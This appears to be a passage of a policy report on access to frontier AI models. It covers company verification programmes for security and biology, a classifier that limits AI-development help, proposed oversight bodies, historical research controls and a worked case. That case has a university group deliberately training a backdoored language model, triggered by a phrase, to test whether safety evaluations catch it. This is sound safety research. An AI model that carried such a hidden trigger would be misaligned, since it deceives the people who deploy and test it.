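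Anthropic chose the members itself. Organisations lobbied the company for access for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was invited but learned after the US order of 12 June that it could no longer take part, according to Techzine. Companies such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase kept their access.

Glasswing's members also included Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals in AI. In June Anthropic offered members an upgrade to Mythos 5. If Google accepted, it had a Claude model without the frontier-development safeguard, while students had to work with the safeguard in place. Google's access was for security work, so Anthropic was apparently willing to rely on an agreement with a company it knew.

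In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its Cyber Verification Program, which has published rules and three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them.

- Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations, including universities. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
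- Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them. They need evidence of their skill, such as a testing accreditation or a redacted report of earlier work, and can have up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems like power grids, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no deadline.

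Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic advises them to do so if they have stronger evidence. In its instructions for them, Anthropic doesn't mention review by anyone else. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September, but it does not give a number. At that point only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The other safeguards stay on, so an approved biologist who trains a large protein model could presumably still trigger the frontier-development classifier.

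OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models. Adults with a paid account can apply for it after they verify their identity and register a physical security key. Daybreak Red adds specialised hacking models and is open only to organisations. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It describes no appeal process. In April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reported. A later $1 billion commitment gives priority to defenders with few resources, such as community banks and water systems, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*.

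OpenAI has a separate scheme for biology. Under the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must show that its research purpose fits its mission, and OpenAI can end its access at any time without a refund.

Approval does not guarantee access to the newest model either. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI expected to give Daybreak Blue users Astra's advanced hacking abilities after a small group of testers had tried them. In November, Blue users still had Astra with its standard safeguards, and only Daybreak Red had reduced safeguards.

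Neither company appears to offer an equivalent for AI researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists only the programmes for security and life sciences. OpenAI has announced no classifier that limits AI research, so it has nothing to exempt researchers from. Anthropic offers academics up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme, but the credits do not remove the safeguard. Anthropic's judging decisions in that programme are "final and binding".

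Vetting AI researchers would be harder than vetting security testers, who can show an accreditation or a public record of vulnerabilities found. Nobody accredits people who train language models, and many of the most qualified work for Anthropic's competitors.

### Five alternatives

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of companies and governments "might be the ideal home" for this kind of cybersecurity work in the medium term. Six months later, it moved Glasswing's members into its own programme. An independent body could also suit AI research. Most of the options below are proposals, so the table describes how each would probably work.

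| Option | Who would appoint it | What it could see | How it could enforce its decisions | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body with common rules | Its member companies | What members agree to share | Fines or expulsion under the membership contract | Could bind members before a release; no power over other developers |
| Licensed private regulator | The government licenses it; a developer hires it | Whatever its licence requires, including flagged conversations | Withdraws certification, after which the government can penalise the developer | Could test a model before release; little it could do afterwards |
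| Public research-access board | Government or parliament | Applicants' plans and the developer's reasons for refusing | Orders the developer to give access, if a law allows it | Little to decide, since anyone can download the model |
| Legal protection for testers | Nobody; courts or a regulator apply the law | What an ordinary customer can see | Gives testers a defence against lawsuits and suspensions | Testers can already study their own copy; protection from licence terms might help |
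| International agreement | Member states | What states let inspectors examine | Diplomatic pressure, trade measures or loss of shared benefits | Could set common rules for releases, but could not recall copies |

An industry body would be the quickest to create. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. It could keep a single list of approved researchers, so that a university could apply once instead of to each company. But all the members would benefit from keeping newcomers out, and a joint refusal would carry more antitrust risk than one company's refusal.

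American stockbrokers have a similar arrangement with more outside control. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers, but the law requires most firms to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its main rules. A broker it punishes can appeal to the commission and then to a court. An AI body with those features would be much fairer to applicants than a club of leading companies, but it would need legislation and would be much slower.

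Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators in 2019, before Anthropic existed. The government would set the required result, and private regulators would compete to find ways of achieving it. Each developer would have to hire one of them. For a frontier-development safeguard, the government might require at least 80% of flags to be correct, and a regulator would check by sampling flagged conversations. Developers would be tempted to hire the most lenient regulator, which is why Anthropic's proposal for an agency would let the government assign evaluators. The deeper problem is that someone must define a correct flag. If the government does not decide whether a chipmaker's request counts as frontier development, the decision will fall to private regulators paid by the developers they oversee.

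A public research-access board would decide which people and projects get access. The European Union has a similar system for social media. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to ask a national regulator to approve them for access to data held by the largest online platforms. The regulator checks, among other things, that they are independent of commercial interests. The platform then has 15 days to request a change, for instance to protect trade secrets, and the regulator decides on the request. A similar board for AI would make the company justify a refusal, whereas today the applicant has to persuade the company.

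Biology has a more local version in the biosafety committees at US universities, which review risky experiments under national rules. In August the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed strengthening these committees, widening the rules to cover all biohazards and removing red tape for low-risk work (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The NIH can insist on the committees because it funds much of the country's medical research and universities depend on its grants. Anthropic and OpenAI do not depend on such grants, so a board could bind them only through a law or their own consent.

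AI companies might let an independent body make some of these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed up to £100 million to the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit, mostly as computing, credits and trusted access to their models. According to a government announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will work on detecting outbreaks and developing treatments. It will use the models for its own research but has no role in deciding who else may use them.

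Legal protection for testers would leave the developer in charge but make its decisions easier to check. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre, then at MIT, asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Independent organisations could vet the testers or hear their appeals. Testers could then send thousands of harmless requests to measure the false-positive rate without losing their accounts. The protection would cover testing the limit, but not bypassing it to train a model with Fable 5.

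Only an international agreement could cover developers in every major country. On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law. The proposal does not yet name a body, give inspectors any powers or mention limits on customers.

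Such an agreement could follow the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. It could promise researchers in member countries access to leading models in exchange for inspections of large data centres. That access would have mattered to ENISA in June. But the United States would have to agree to share, and it has reportedly made even Britain's official testers wait for new models.

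### How earlier limits on research fared

Governments and scientists have tried to draw lines around research before, with mixed results.

In the 1970s, academics began publishing strong ciphers, a field that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had largely had to itself. After several disputes, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors did not have to make them. A five-member committee would hear disagreements, with three members chosen from people nominated by the National Academy of Sciences. Many authors took part, and the agency objected to few papers. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish one by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Voluntary review put little burden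 on authors while the agency asked for little, but it could not stop someone who refused to comply.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission, appointed by the president, in charge of information about making nuclear weapons. By law, such information was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, still tested a bomb in 1949. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

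Controls on nuclear materials lasted better. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Only specialised plants can produce these materials, and inspectors can measure them. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Advice on distributed training is more like the magazine article, except that much of it is already in textbooks and free software.

The influenza case is closest to a board that judges individual projects. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not order this, but the journals delayed publication. In March 2012 the board reviewed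 revised papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously on the Wisconsin paper and by 12 votes to 6 on the Dutch one. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

The board saw the research only when it was finished, so withholding the details was almost the only option left. Later limits applied to the experiments themselves. Flu researchers paused them voluntarily for a year from January 2012, and the US government stopped funding some of them from 2014 to 2017. It then set up a panel to review proposals before paying for them, but kept the members' names secret. The public learned from a news report in 2019 that the panel had approved two flu projects. The funding limit applied to laboratories that wanted US government funding. A board that decides on access to AI systems should therefore review a project before the work starts and publish its decisions.

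### One applicant, three routes

Suppose a university group wants to train a 7-billion-weight language model that behaves well until a certain phrase appears in its input. The group will then check whether standard safety tests find this deliberate flaw. Two of the group's eight members are foreign students, one from France and one from India.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token of text. For 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, that comes to 8.4 × 10²² calculations, less than 1% of the 10²⁵ at which Anthropic's proposed agency would begin to regulate a developer. A cluster of 256 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of its peak speed, would finish in about ten days. The group wants Fable 5.1 to help it prepare the text and find out why the training job keeps stalling.

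#### A company scheme

Today there is no scheme the group can apply to. If the classifier mistakenly flags the stalled job, the group can only report the error and make do with an Opus model's answer.

The loss from restricting access could be significant. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 made seven open biology models run up to 2.5 times as fast on an H100, partly by writing custom kernels. It noted that academic laboratories often cannot afford that kind of engineering.

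If Anthropic created an AI research tier modelled on its cybersecurity programme, the university would apply as an organisation, give its registration details and describe the project. The group might get an answer within days and would probably succeed, since it has a clear safety purpose and nothing to sell. But the higher cybersecurity tiers require background checks and organisation-controlled devices, which are awkward for students who work on their own laptops. Collaborators at another university would have to apply separately. If Anthropic decided that the model competed with Claude, the group's only recourse would be to reapply to Anthropic a week later.

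#### A government licence

The effect on the group would depend on how the government wrote the rule. Under one like the June order, the six American members could use the model freely, while the French and Indian students would each need a licence. Without one, they could not run the shared coding agent. The first clearances for Mythos 5 took two weeks, and a small university group would probably be near the end of the queue.

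A decision on an ordinary export licence can take up to 90 days. If the department refuses, the applicant can appeal, but the appeal goes to a senior official in the same department. The export statute also exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of government agencies.

A rule based on computing power would be much easier on the group. The group's 256 H100s are about a third of the limit in the November rule on rented chips. If a government used that limit for AI research generally, the group would need no licence and nobody would have to judge its motives. A careless start-up with the same number of chips and a leading company's small test would also be exempt.

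#### An independent board

The group would send the board a short plan stating the model's size, the chips to be used, the funders, and what will happen to the flawed model afterwards. The classifier lacks this information when it processes an error log. The board could approve the project on condition that the group uses no more computing than it stated, does not publish the weights, and lets the board read a sample of its flagged conversations. Anthropic would then have to switch off the frontier-development classifier for the project's account.

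Anthropic could object, for example because a competitor was funding the research. The board would decide and publish its reasons. Either side could then appeal to a separate panel, so that the board would not just replace one final decision with another.

The process would be slower than a company's two-day review. If the board met monthly, a student whose training job stalled on the first day of term could wait weeks for help. Approving whole projects in advance would avoid most of these delays, but a company could then pay a university group to apply and use the account for its own work. To detect this, the board would need to check the group's funding and compare the account's activity with the approved plan, which would require some of the developer's traffic records.

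A university safety project is an easy case for the board. A start-up that applied to train a model of the same size to sell would be harder, because the board would have to decide whether a commercial purpose counts against an applicant. Counting it would protect the leading companies from competition. Otherwise, a rival with good safeguards could qualify for Anthropic's best model, and Anthropic would have to accept that or challenge the decision. Either applicant could still download an open-weight model and carry on with weaker help, no matter who refused it.
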